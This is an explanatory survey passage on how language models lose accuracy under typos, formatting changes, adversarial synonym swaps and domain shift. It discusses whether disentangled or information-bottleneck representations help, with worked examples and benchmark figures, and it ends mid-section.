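# Why language models fail under small input perturbations and domain shift, and whether disentangled representations make them more robust

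## Small perturbations, domain shift and disentanglement defined

A language model is a neural network that learns statistical patterns from text and applies them to new text, for example to classify a review, translate a sentence or answer a question. A model is robust if its answers stay correct when the new text differs from the text it learned from. A small perturbation is a minor change to the input, such as a typo, a synonym or an extra space, that leaves the correct answer the same. Domain shift is a change in the kind of text, as when a model that learned from film reviews has to judge restaurant reviews. Models lose accuracy in both cases. *Improving Robustness and Generality of NLP Models Using Disentangled Representations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2020; NLP is natural language processing) proposes one remedy for both, which is to replace the single internal summary that a model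 makes of its input with several "disentangled" ones. Whether this is plausible depends a good deal on what "disentangled" means, and researchers have used the word for at least three different things.

### From a text to a label

A sentiment classifier might have to label the film review "A slow start, but the ending is wonderful" as positive or negative. It first splits the review, x, into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A neural network then turns the tokens into a vector z, the representation of the review. In the base version of BERT, a 2018 Google language model that appears throughout this literature, z has 768 numbers. A final layer maps z to one score per label, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With logits of 2 for positive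 and −1 for negative, the probability of "positive" is about 0.95.

Researchers write this as x → z → y, where y is the label. Training adjusts all the stages together, and in the plain version only errors in y count, so nothing forces the network to keep the reviewer's opinion in one part of z and the film's genre, or the reviewer's spelling, in another. Wu and colleagues attribute both failures to this lack of separation. They hypothesize that z fits the training text too closely, that features specific to one domain are entangled with general ones, and that unfamiliar wording then disrupts the mapping from x to z. Because the final layer receives only z, a typo can change the label only by moving z across the boundary where the two logits are equal.

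### Small perturbations

A character perturbation of the review changes "wonderful" to "wodnerful". A word perturbation replaces "wonderful" with "marvellous". A formatting perturbation changes no words but adds, say, five spaces before and after the text. A human reader would call the review positive in all three cases.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a method for re-running standard tests with altered inputs, sorts small perturbations into four groups: word manipulation, such as typos, split or merged words, and extra spaces; padding with spaces, quotation marks or newlines at both ends; added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase; and paraphrase. Some of these changes are not especially small. The default typo setting, for example, gives each word a 50 per cent chance of being misspelled. A change counts as a small perturbation if it leaves the expected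 answer the same and removes nothing that a reader needs to reach it. Changing "the ending is wonderful" to "the ending is not wonderful" adds only four characters, but it doesn't count because it changes the expected answer.

Romanou and colleagues checked whether real perturbations meet the standard. They took the four types most likely to damage meaning (typos, word splits, word merges and the deletion of minor words) and had GPT-5 judge 2,400 altered questions. It flagged five. The failures came from changes to words that carry logic or quantity, such as a split inside "greater than". Three expert annotators labelled a smaller sample, and their judgements matched GPT-5's 94 per cent of the time.

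Two texts that are equivalent to a reader can give the network quite different inputs, because a misspelt word may break into different tokens. Romanou and colleagues used a separate embedding model to turn original and altered texts (excluding paraphrases) into vectors. They then measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for each pair, which is 1 when both point the same way. The average was 0.962. This is only slightly reassuring, because a review whose z is already near the boundary needs only a small shift to change its label, and an average over all directions does not show how far z moved toward the boundary.

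### How an attack searches, and what it measures

Random typos test how a model copes with ordinary noise, while an adversarial attack searches for a change that makes the model fail. *TextAttack* (Morris et al., 2020), which presents a widely used toolkit for such attacks, divides an attack into four components: a goal (usually a wrong label), constraints on which changes count as valid, a transformation that generates candidate changes, and a search method that queries the model and picks among them.

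A typical word attack on the film review first ranks the words by how much the prediction depends on them, with "wonderful" probably at the top. It tries each candidate synonym for that word and keeps the one that most lowers the probability of "positive". If the label has not flipped, it moves to the next word. Because this greedy search never revisits an earlier choice, it can miss a damaging combination of synonyms that a fuller search would find.

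The limits on the search matter as much as the method. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, found that earlier work had set them so differently that its results did not compare, and that some attacks would change every word in a sentence to succeed. They fixed four limits:

- a minimum similarity of 0.84 between the original and the altered text, as scored by a sentence-embedding model
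- at most 50 candidate substitutes per word
- a maximum share of altered words, 30 per cent for short news items and 10 per cent for long film reviews
- at most 50 queries to the model per word of text

For a film review of average length in their data (208 words), this allows 20 altered words and 10,400 queries, so the resulting changes are unlike a typist's mistakes.

Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the search has finished. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) calls this "after-attack accuracy". Researchers report it next to clean accuracy, the score on unaltered text. In *Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Perspective for Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao and Mao (2022) report that BERT had a clean accuracy of 86.5 per cent on film reviews. Its accuracy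 fell to 15.3 per cent under an attack that edits characters and to 4.4 per cent under one that swaps in synonyms. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack causes the model to get wrong, which was about 95 per cent for the synonym attack.

Accuracy under attack depends on both the model and the attack. It is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the worst valid changes, because the attack's search may have missed them. A defence can therefore raise accuracy under attack either by leaving fewer damaging changes to find or by making them harder to find, and the accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

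### Domain shift and the three adaptation settings

Now suppose the film classifier has to label restaurant reviews. It has learned little about words like "undercooked", which hardly ever appear in film reviews. Some familiar words also express a different sentiment in restaurant reviews. For example, "predictable" is a criticism when it describes a plot but may well be praise when it describes a kitchen.

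Formal definitions differ on whether both cases count as domain shift. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) defines a domain by the joint distribution P(x, y) of texts and labels, so either kind of change makes a new domain. *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (Ramponi and Plank, 2020) defines it by the feature space and the distribution of inputs P(x). It assigns the link from text to label, P(y|x), to the task, which domain adaptation normally holds fixed. On this definition, "undercooked" is domain shift, specifically covariate shift (a change in the inputs), while "predictable" is closer to a change of task. If restaurant reviewers were simply more generous, with 80 per cent of their reviews positive against 50 per cent for films, that would be label shift, a change in P(y).

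In practice, researchers use "domain" more loosely than either definition. Ramponi and Plank note that it may refer to topic, style, genre or linguistic register, and usually means whatever separates one available dataset from another. They add that nobody has settled whether Twitter, for example, is one domain or many.

Small perturbations fit the same scheme. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats altered texts as draws from a distribution around the original text, so a typo is a very slight domain shift. This gives some reason to hope that one remedy could work for both, but the survey also cites methods that help with one kind of shift and make a model worse on another. In practice, text from a new domain, such as restaurant reviews, exists before anyone builds a classifier, whereas an attack tailors its text to the model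 under test.

A fall in accuracy on a new domain does not by itself show that a model generalises badly. Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment, adapted here to the running example. A classifier trained on film reviews scores 90 on films and 75 on restaurants. Its source drop, measured against its score on films, is 15 points. Suppose the same model would have scored 80 on restaurants if trained on restaurant reviews. Then the target drop, measured against that score, is only 5 points, and the other 10 reflect a harder domain. If the restaurant-trained model had scored 70, the film-trained one would have beaten it, and there would be no failure of transfer to explain. Most studies report only the source drop, because measuring the target drop requires enough labelled target text to train on.

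How much target text a method may use is also what distinguishes the adaptation settings:

- **Labelled target data.** The developer has many labelled film reviews and a small number of labelled restaurant reviews. This is supervised domain adaptation.
- **Unlabelled target data.** The developer has restaurant reviews but nobody has marked them positive or negative. The model can still learn the vocabulary and the style. This is unsupervised domain adaptation.
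- **No target data.** The model meets its first restaurant review in the test. Researchers speak of domain generalisation or out-of-distribution generalisation, or, in the phrase of *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), "generalization without adaptation".

Papers do not always use these terms reliably. Wu and colleagues describe their experiments as domain adaptation, but they train on no target text, labelled or unlabelled, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of methods that do. For large models prompted with worked examples, Calderon and colleagues use "domain shift" to mean that the examples come from one domain and the question from another. Strictly speaking, "no target data" is rarely true of such models, because their pretraining text very likely includes text from the target domain, such as restaurant reviews.

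### Entropy, mutual information and total correlation

Most work on disentangling uses three quantities from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable Y that takes the value y with probability p(y), it is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y). If half of all reviews are positive, the entropy of the label is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms; the same amount in base 2 is one bit.)

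Mutual information is the reduction in that uncertainty from knowing another variable: I(Y;W) = H(Y) − H(Y|W). Let W record whether a review contains the word "wonderful", and assume, generously, that 80 per cent of positive reviews and 20 per cent of negative ones contain it. Knowing W then makes one label 80 per cent likely, which leaves 0.50 nats of entropy, so the word carries 0.19 nats of information about the label. Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent.

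Total correlation (TC) extends this to any number of variables. For a representation in K parts it is

TC(z1, …, zK) = H(z1) + … + H(zK) − H(z1, …, zK),

the uncertainty of the parts taken one by one, less their uncertainty taken together. The same number is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between the joint distribution of the parts and the product of their separate distributions. It is zero only if all the parts are independent. For two parts it equals their mutual information. For three or more it can detect dependence that no pair shows: let z1 and z2 be fair coin flips and let z3 be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Any two of these are independent, but any two also fix the third, and the TC is 3 ln 2 − 2 ln 2 = 0.69 nats.

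Two jointly Gaussian variables with variance 1 and correlation r give a sense of scale for total correlation (TC). Each variable has entropy 0.5 ln(2πe), and the pair has joint entropy ln(2πe) + 0.5 ln(1 − r²). Subtracting the joint entropy from the sum of the individual entropies gives TC = −0.5 ln(1 − r²). This is 0.14 nats at r = 0.5 and 0.83 nats at r = 0.9, and it grows without limit as r approaches 1.

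Two parts of a representation can be near-duplicates and still have zero TC if TC is measured for one input at a time. Wu and colleagues write their penalty this way, conditioned on the input x. For example, suppose x is a standard normal variable and the two parts are noisy copies of it, z1 = x + e1 and z2 = x + e2, where e1 and e2 are independent noise terms with variance 1. When x is fixed, only the noise varies, so the TC given x is zero. When x varies as it does over a dataset, each part has variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 0.5 and their TC is 0.14 nats. If the noise variance is 0.1 instead, the correlation is 0.91 and the TC over the data is 0.88 nats, but the TC given x is still zero.

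### Three meanings of "disentangled"

*Representation Learning* (2012), a review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent, made prominent the idea that a network should disentangle its input. Data such as an image arise from several interacting sources (an object, the light, the shadows), and the review recommends representations that keep these factors separate. It contrasts them with invariant representations, which drop whatever is irrelevant to the task, roughly as the information bottleneck also aims to do. A disentangled representation separates the factors and discards as little as is practical. Later authors have defined this separation precisely, but their definitions do not always agree, as a toy representation of film reviews can show. Let a be the reviewer's opinion of the acting and b the opinion of the plot, each a standard normal variable over the reviews.

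*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) defines disentanglement through **statistical independence**: the density must split into a product of one-dimensional factors, each tied to its own latent variable. Wu and colleagues call parts disentangled when their total correlation (TC), given x, is zero. But independent parts can still have nearly equal values, and each can mix several meanings. Suppose a and b are unrelated, standardized scores for acting and plot, and set z1 = (a + b)/100 and z2 = (a − b)/100. The covariance of z1 and z2 is zero, so they are independent if they are jointly Gaussian. Yet they typically differ by only about 0.02, and each mixes acting and plot.

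Wu and colleagues also offer a version that uses the Euclidean distance between the parts, assuming that distance reflects how distinct the features are. But parts that are far apart can hold the same information. If z1 = a + b and z2 = a + b + 100, the parts are always 100 apart, yet both contain the same mix of a and b, so either one completely determines the other. Distance also depends on units. Multiplying both parts by ten makes them ten times as far apart but leaves their total correlation (TC) unchanged.

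**Each matching one meaningful factor.** In the causal definition that *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) adopts, each part of the representation encodes at most one factor. A part passes the test if it keeps its value when we hold its factor fixed and forcibly change all the others. If z1 = a/100 and z2 = b/100, where a is the acting score and b is the plot score, both parts pass, since changing one score doesn't affect the other part. But the parts can still be statistically dependent, because films with good acting tend to have good plots. If a and b have a correlation of 0.5, the parts have a TC of 0.14 nats, and they usually lie within about 0.01 of each other.

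That last example is a problem for much of the literature, because real factors usually do correlate. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) observes that existing definitions and metrics often assume independent factors, and proposes a definition that remains valid without that assumption. The definition requires each variable in the representation to be sufficient and minimal, which roughly means that the variable keeps all the information about its factor and nothing more.

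Some papers also combine the meanings of disentanglement. Zhao and Mao describe disentangling as encoding different factors in separate spaces, each with its own meaning, but they minimise the mutual information between two such spaces. Mutual information stays the same if the spaces are swapped, so it cannot determine which space encodes which factor, and Zhao and Mao use labels to do that.

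## How much accuracy models lose to small perturbations and new domains

Recent language models still lose accuracy, often between one and fifteen percentage points, when a question contains typos or stray spaces. The loss depends a good deal on how much of the text the tester corrupts. Losses from a new domain are harder to quantify. They have a well-known theoretical upper bound, but some of its terms are difficult to measure, and part of the difference between two domains may not appear in the text.

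### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on their altered questions: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 with its reasoning set to the minimum, and six open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) from the Qwen and Llama families. The questions came from six multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, science, common misconceptions, mathematics and logic. Each model had to put the letter of its answer inside a tag, and a program compared that letter with the correct one.

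The table shows each model's accuracy on the original questions and how many percentage points it loses under the most damaging perturbation in each group. All figures are averages over the six tests.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Word changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
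| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Putting five quotation marks on each side of the question caused the largest loss, cutting the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 43.5 to 21.9 per cent. This is the source of the paper's headline figure of about 21 per cent. Random guessing among four options would score 25 per cent, so the quotation marks probably did more than make the questions harder to understand. A likely explanation is that the model often failed to give its answer in the required form. An earlier version of the paper put the maximum loss at 12 per cent, which some later work still quotes, including Tran (2026) in *perturber*.

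Claude lost the most accuracy (6.5 points) when random runs of spaces interrupted the text, and it lost 4.3 points to typos. GPT-5 lost the most to typos. Reporting only the worst perturbation in a group makes the losses look larger than a typical user would experience. The average loss over all six kinds of word change is 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5. The losses also vary a lot from test to test. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six tests, the 95 per cent interval for the worst word-level loss ran from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5, so it is unclear which model is more robust.

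Small differences in the table probably mean little. For example, padding the question with spaces raised Claude's accuracy by 1.5 points, though it is hard to see why that would help. GPT-4o's paraphrases barely lowered most models' accuracy and raised that of two Llama models by two or three points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's rewording may standardise a question and make it easier, in which case the test understates how much a human paraphrase would lower accuracy.

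They also report that a single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63 per cent of cases. Any swap among the six counts as a change, and the two 70B Llama models start only 1.7 points apart on average, so a small shift in scores can change the ranking. Tran describes the figure as a reversal between two models, which overstates it. The rank correlations are more informative because they measure how much the order changed, with 1 meaning no change. Spaces around punctuation gave a correlation of 0.91, while newlines before and after the question gave 0.63. Formatting therefore matters to a buyer comparing two similar models on a leaderboard, but it would seldom put the weakest model first.

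### Splitting the variance

A model's answers to individual questions can change while its average accuracy stays put. To measure this, Romanou and colleagues record each answer as 1 (right) or 0 (wrong) and split the variance of these numbers in two:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within questions.

Variance between questions reflects item difficulty, because some questions are consistently easier for the model than others. Variance within questions comes from different answers to different versions of the same question, so it reflects prompt sensitivity. Brittleness is the within-question variance divided by the total variance.

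Suppose a model answers four questions in four versions each:

| Question | Original | Typos | Extra spaces | Quotation marks | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

The model scores 50 per cent on every version, so someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the perturbations have no effect. A variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance within each question is 0.25 for B and C and zero for A and D, which averages 0.125. The shares in the last column have a variance of (0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.25)/4 = 0.125. The two parts add up to 0.25, and brittleness is 0.125/0.25, or 50 per cent.

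Romanou and colleagues found brittleness of roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones, which had lower total variance. Tran gives an example of the same effect from a science test, where replacing words with others that people easily confuse had almost no net effect on any model's accuracy but changed around fifty answers on each model, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

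Brittleness can be high even for a model that rarely fails. Suppose a model answers 99 of 100 questions correctly in every version and the last one correctly in half of its versions. The total variance is 0.995 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0050 and the within-question part is 0.25/100 = 0.0025, so its brittleness is again about 50 per cent. Because brittleness measures the share of the total variance that comes from flips, a developer who wants to know how often flips happen has to count them separately.

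Brittleness scores are comparable only between models tested on the same set of perturbations, because a harsher set would raise every model's score. Romanou and colleagues also ran each condition only once, so the within-question part includes any randomness in a model's answers to an identical question. They therefore treat this part as an upper bound on the effect of the wording. Repeating the unaltered questions would have helped to separate that effect from the randomness.

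### Reasoning, code and unreadable answers

Written reasoning only slightly reduced the accuracy Claude Opus 4.5 lost when Romanou and colleagues added typos and extra spaces to questions and deleted minor words. Without reasoning, accuracy fell 2.79 points, from 92.00 to 89.21 per cent. With reasoning, it fell 2.38 points, from 93.02 to 90.64 per cent, a loss about 15 per cent smaller. GPT-5 graded the written reasoning out of 100 and gave it two or three points less when the question was perturbed. Lower grades were associated with wrong answers. This fits the researchers' view that perturbations damage the reasoning too, although a hard question could also produce both poor reasoning and a wrong answer.

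Claude's clean accuracy is 92 per cent in the reasoning test and 78.6 per cent in the main results. The reasoning test leaves out questions for which the program could not find an answer in the model's output, which probably explains much of the gap. The same three perturbations lowered Claude's accuracy by an average of 5.1 points in the main results and 2.8 points in the reasoning test, so answers that the program could not read may account for a fair part of the loss in the main results. This is a guess, because the two analyses may also weight the six tests differently.

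Accuracy falls much more when the task is to write code. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, word-level perturbations cut the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6 to 1.8 per cent and that of Qwen3 32B from 37.2 to 0.9 per cent. The models copied the damage into their programs, writing "numbe r" instead of "number", and the programs no longer ran. This is a serious failure for a user who wants working code, but it is weak evidence about whether the model understood the problem.

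Results on school mathematics were less uniform. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step word problems, padding cut Qwen3 32B's accuracy from 65.1 to 20.5 per cent but Llama 3.3 70B's only from 53.8 to 49.2. Added context raised the Llama model's accuracy to 65.6. Combining perturbations usually lowered accuracy further. For Qwen3 8B on the general-knowledge test, some pairs lowered it by up to about 45 per cent, and the size of the loss depended on which change came first.

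### A larger catalogue, and stricter checks of meaning

Comparing such results across studies is difficult when every group writes its own typo generator. Tran built perturber, a software library of 68 perturbations in 11 families, to fix the definitions. One "family" is a control that returns the text unchanged. The others are:

- **Word level:** typos, synonyms, split words and dropped minor words.
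- **Character:** look-alike letters, changes of case and invisible characters.
- **Formatting:** tabs, line wrapping and list markers.
- **Schema:** reordered parts of a formal data description, with the same data still valid.
- **Normalization:** equivalent dates, abbreviations or quotation styles.
- **Padding:** characters before and after the text.
- **Context:** a persona or a note of urgency in front of the question.
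- **Paraphrasing:** rewording, a change of register, or translation into another language and back.
- **Reasoning:** reordered premises or a negated form of the question.
- **Adversarial:** hidden instructions, some of which the catalogue marks as unsuitable for robustness tests because they change the task.

Tran used Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether the original and altered texts in 313 pairs had the same meaning. All the formatting, normalization and padding changes passed, but only 74 per cent of word-level changes did. Romanou and colleagues' judge rejected almost none of their altered texts, probably because it only had to check whether the expected answer still held, which is the relevant standard for an accuracy test. They also prevented their typo generator from changing equations.

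A stronger check is to ask experts to answer both versions. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) did this for clinical triage, where a model recommends what a patient should do, and kept only cases in which the clinicians' majority verdict was the same before and after the rewording. On these cases, colourful language still cut a Qwen model's accuracy from 78.5 to 67.1 per cent on one task, and an uncertain tone cut GPT-4o's from 96.0 to 86.6 per cent on another. Individual clinicians can change their answers without changing the majority verdict, so some difference in meaning may remain, but only a large number of such cases would explain losses of around ten points.

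### Newer models

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 date from 2025 and have since been replaced, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in 2026, loses about as much accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a typo in 10 per cent of the words in four sets of questions. Replacing one letter with that of a neighbouring key cut GPT-5.4's average accuracy from 90.8 to 81.5 per cent, and swapping two adjacent letters cut it to 85.8 per cent. With the model's reasoning effort set to high, the losses grew to 14.7 points for wrong keys and 8.7 points for swapped letters.

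These figures are less certain than the ones for small open models in the same study. GPT-5.4 answered only 100 questions from each set, so each average has a standard error of about two points. On one set, the swapped letters even seemed to raise its accuracy by three points. This sample is too small to establish that reasoning makes GPT-5.4 more fragile, and that claim also conflicts with the small benefit that Romanou and colleagues found for Claude.

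A model can lose more accuracy to a perturbation and still answer more questions correctly. When GPT-4o answered GSM8K questions directly, swapped letters lowered its accuracy from 42 to 40 per cent. When it reasoned first, they lowered its accuracy from 90 to 70 per cent. The drop was ten times as large with reasoning, but accuracy on the misspelt questions was still 30 percentage points higher.

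The amount of damage to the text affects accuracy more than small differences between studies do. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model from 2026, scored 84.5 per cent on clean GSM8K questions. Its score fell to 76.0 per cent when 5 per cent of the words contained mistyped letters, 70.6 per cent when 10 per cent did, 46.1 per cent when 20 per cent did and 19.1 per cent when 30 per cent did. Adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" had almost no effect, so longer questions alone do not explain the loss. Zhu and colleagues attribute it mainly to the model splitting misspelt words into unusual fragments.

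Some of these changes are not small perturbations in the sense used so far, because swapping two digits can turn 15 into 51, which changes the problem. In a sample of GSM8K questions that four open-weight models had answered correctly, swapping characters led to a wrong answer in 77 per cent of cases when the swap changed a number and in 33 per cent otherwise. The mathematics results therefore overstate fragility to harmless typos, though 33 per cent is still high.

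Models lose less accuracy on milder tests. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text. The overall loss at the higher intensity was 0.6 to 1.8 points, and keyboard typos reduced accuracy by 0.9 to 4.0 points. The models' stated probabilities also became less reliable, sometimes when accuracy barely changed, which matters in applications that pass uncertain cases to a person.

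Robustness also varies widely among models of similar ability. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting user requests by purpose. Typos lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 1.3 points and that of other competitive models by between 6.9 and 26. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the most accurate model on clean text, lost almost nine times as much as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The test used 500 requests and a single random set of typos, so the exact ranking may change if the test is repeated, but the range is too wide to be mostly chance.

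Larger models seem less sensitive to small perturbations, but they still lose accuracy. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 open-weight models and found that larger size, further training on labelled examples, and worked examples in the prompt all reduce sensitivity. They measured changes in how combinations of input words contribute to the output, not lost accuracy. In Brittlebench, the worst word-level accuracy loss within the Qwen family also falls with size, from 9.3 points at 4 billion parameters to 7.5 at 32 billion, so an eightfold increase in size removed about a fifth of the loss.

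Older work reports much larger figures. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Sclar and colleagues in which accuracy differed by up to 76 points between two equivalent prompt formats, and another result in which the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B differed by 45 points. These figures compare the extremes among many formats, so they don't estimate how much accuracy a current model would lose from an ordinary formatting change.

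### A bound on error in a new domain

A tester can generate typos at will and compare each question with its original. Domain shift offers no such pairs, because a restaurant review is not an altered film review. One approach is to ask how large the error in the new domain could possibly be. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave a bound for a classifier h with two possible labels, chosen from a set H of classifiers:

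target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½d + λ.

The divergence d compares pairs of classifiers in H. For each pair, take the share of source texts on which the two disagree and the share of target texts on which they disagree. The largest difference between these shares, over all pairs, is ½d. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in H can achieve, adding its error on the source to its error on the target. (With a finite sample of texts, the bound also needs a term for sampling error.)

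Suppose a film-review classifier has a source error of 0.08, half the divergence is 0.10, and λ is 0.03. The bound on its error for restaurant reviews is 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.21. To see why, suppose the best joint classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of film reviews and 2 per cent of restaurant reviews:

1. The film classifier is wrong on 8 per cent of film reviews and the joint classifier on 1 per cent, so they disagree on at most 9 per cent.
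2. Their rate of disagreement can rise by at most 10 points in the new domain, so they disagree on at most 19 per cent of restaurant reviews.
3. The joint classifier is wrong on 2 per cent of restaurant reviews, so the film classifier is wrong on at most 19 + 2 = 21 per cent.

The actual error might be much lower, since the bound assumes the worst at each step.

New vocabulary tends to raise the divergence. Two classifiers may agree on nearly every film review and still treat "undercooked" differently, because the word seldom appears in film reviews. A word whose sentiment changes between domains, such as "predictable", can raise λ. If every classifier in H gives each word a fixed weight, none can treat "predictable" as negative for a film's plot and positive for a restaurant's kitchen. If H includes classifiers that use the surrounding words, they can do both, and λ may stay small.

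But for large networks, the bound can easily become useless. A network that can tell the two kinds of review apart could agree with another network on all film reviews and disagree with it on all restaurant reviews. Half the divergence would then be 1, and the bound would allow an error of 100 per cent. The theory is more useful as a guide to what a representation has to achieve. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues had already identified a good feature representation as crucial to working across domains in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*.

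If the classifier receives only a representation z, the same bound applies to the distributions of z. Removing all trace of the domain from z makes the divergence small, but it may also remove the information that shows whether "predictable" describes a plot or a kitchen, and so raise λ. A developer with unlabelled restaurant reviews can estimate the divergence but needs labels to find out whether λ has risen. Measuring only how well a method aligns two domains therefore doesn't show whether a rise in λ has cancelled the gain.

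### Differences that are not in the text

Even a perfect representation of the text, z, may be insufficient. Suppose that some restaurant reviewers paid for their meals and others ate for free, and that both groups write "A pleasant evening". The sentence accompanies a positive rating 90 per cent of the time among paying customers and 40 per cent among guests. Identical texts produce the same z, so the classifier must make the same prediction for both groups. If the source reviews come from customers and the target reviews from guests, the accuracy of predicting "positive" for this sentence falls from 90 to 40 per cent. Rearranging z cannot fix this, because z contains no information about whether the reviewer paid.

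*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) analyses this problem for methods that adjust source data to resemble the target. A common method is to reweight the source texts. If 1 per cent of film reviews (the source) and 20 per cent of restaurant reviews (the target) mention waiting times, each film review that mentions them counts twenty times. The reweighted texts, if labelled, can then be used to estimate the error on the target, provided that the weights capture every relevant difference between the domains.

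A model can miss a fact for two reasons. The fact may not be in the text, such as who paid for a reviewer's meal. Or the text may contain the fact but the model's representation may not, as when a model compresses a long review into a few hundred numbers. A better representation can help only in the second case. Methods that deliberately discard information risk causing this second problem, since they may discard exactly what differs in the next domain.

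Lin and colleagues bound how far the estimated loss (a numerical measure of the model's errors) can be from the true one:

|bias| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

Here σ is the error in predicting the model's loss from the representation, and ν grows when the adjustment needs more extreme weights. Both can be estimated from data. C_Y measures how much the omitted variables would improve the prediction of the loss, C_D measures how much they would add to the weights, and ρ measures how closely these two effects coincide. Nobody can measure these three without the omitted variables, so the user has to assume a plausible value for their product. If that value is 0.1, with σ = 0.5 and ν = 1.2, the bias is at most 0.06, so the true loss could be as high as 0.26 when the estimate is 0.20.

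One experiment tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on two altered versions of a set of competition mathematics problems. One version changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the logic needed for a solution. The standard adjustment overestimated GPT-4.1's performance on both versions, and by more where the logic had changed. The experiment also compared several models as the source of the representation used in the adjustment. On the problems with new logic, GPT-4.1's own representation appeared least affected by omitted variables, while representations from BERT and other older models missed more of the difference. This supports the idea that a richer representation recovers some of what a weaker one loses.

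They also trained models to minimise the worst-case loss instead of the standard estimate. On sentences rated for how positive they sound, the source and target differed in the writer's intended mood, which the text may not reveal. Performance in the target domain improved until the assumed product reached about 0.8, then declined. For hate speech, with Reddit comments as the source and comments from the social network Gab as the target, the best value was only about 0.06. These were linear models trained on word categories from fixed lexicons, so it is uncertain how much a modern language model would benefit.

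Tests on rewritten problems give some idea of how current models cope with new content, although the problems discussed here are all still mathematical. *GSM-SEM* (2026) changes the meaning of GSM8K problems and reports average accuracy losses of 1.17 to 13.53 per cent across sets of altered problems. The largest losses came from combining changes of meaning with other alterations. Part of the loss may occur because the altered problems are harder.

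## The view that a representation should keep less of its input

BERT's developers trained it to be useful for many tasks, so its representation of a film review contains a lot of information unrelated to whether the reviewer liked the film. One explanation of both failures is that classifiers rely on this extra information. For example, a classifier trained on only 200 reviews may learn to rely on exclamation marks if most of the reviews that contain them happen to be positive. A perturbation that removes them, or a new domain in which people use them to complain, can then change its answer. If z contained no information about exclamation marks, neither change could affect the label.

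Researchers who accept this diagnosis want to remove somewhat different kinds of information. *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2021) targets features that are redundant or irrelevant to the task. *InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) targets noisy information in the vectors of single words. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) targets non-robust features, which predict the label well but are easy for an attacker to change.

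### The information bottleneck and its variational form

All three methods build on the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999. Training should maximise

I(z;y) − β I(z;x).

The first term rewards information about the label, and the second penalises information about the input. β is the penalty per nat. If β is zero, the network can copy the input into z.

Neither term is practical to compute for a deep network, because both depend on the distribution of z over all possible inputs. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced each term with a bound that a network can optimise. Their variational information bottleneck (VIB) works as follows:

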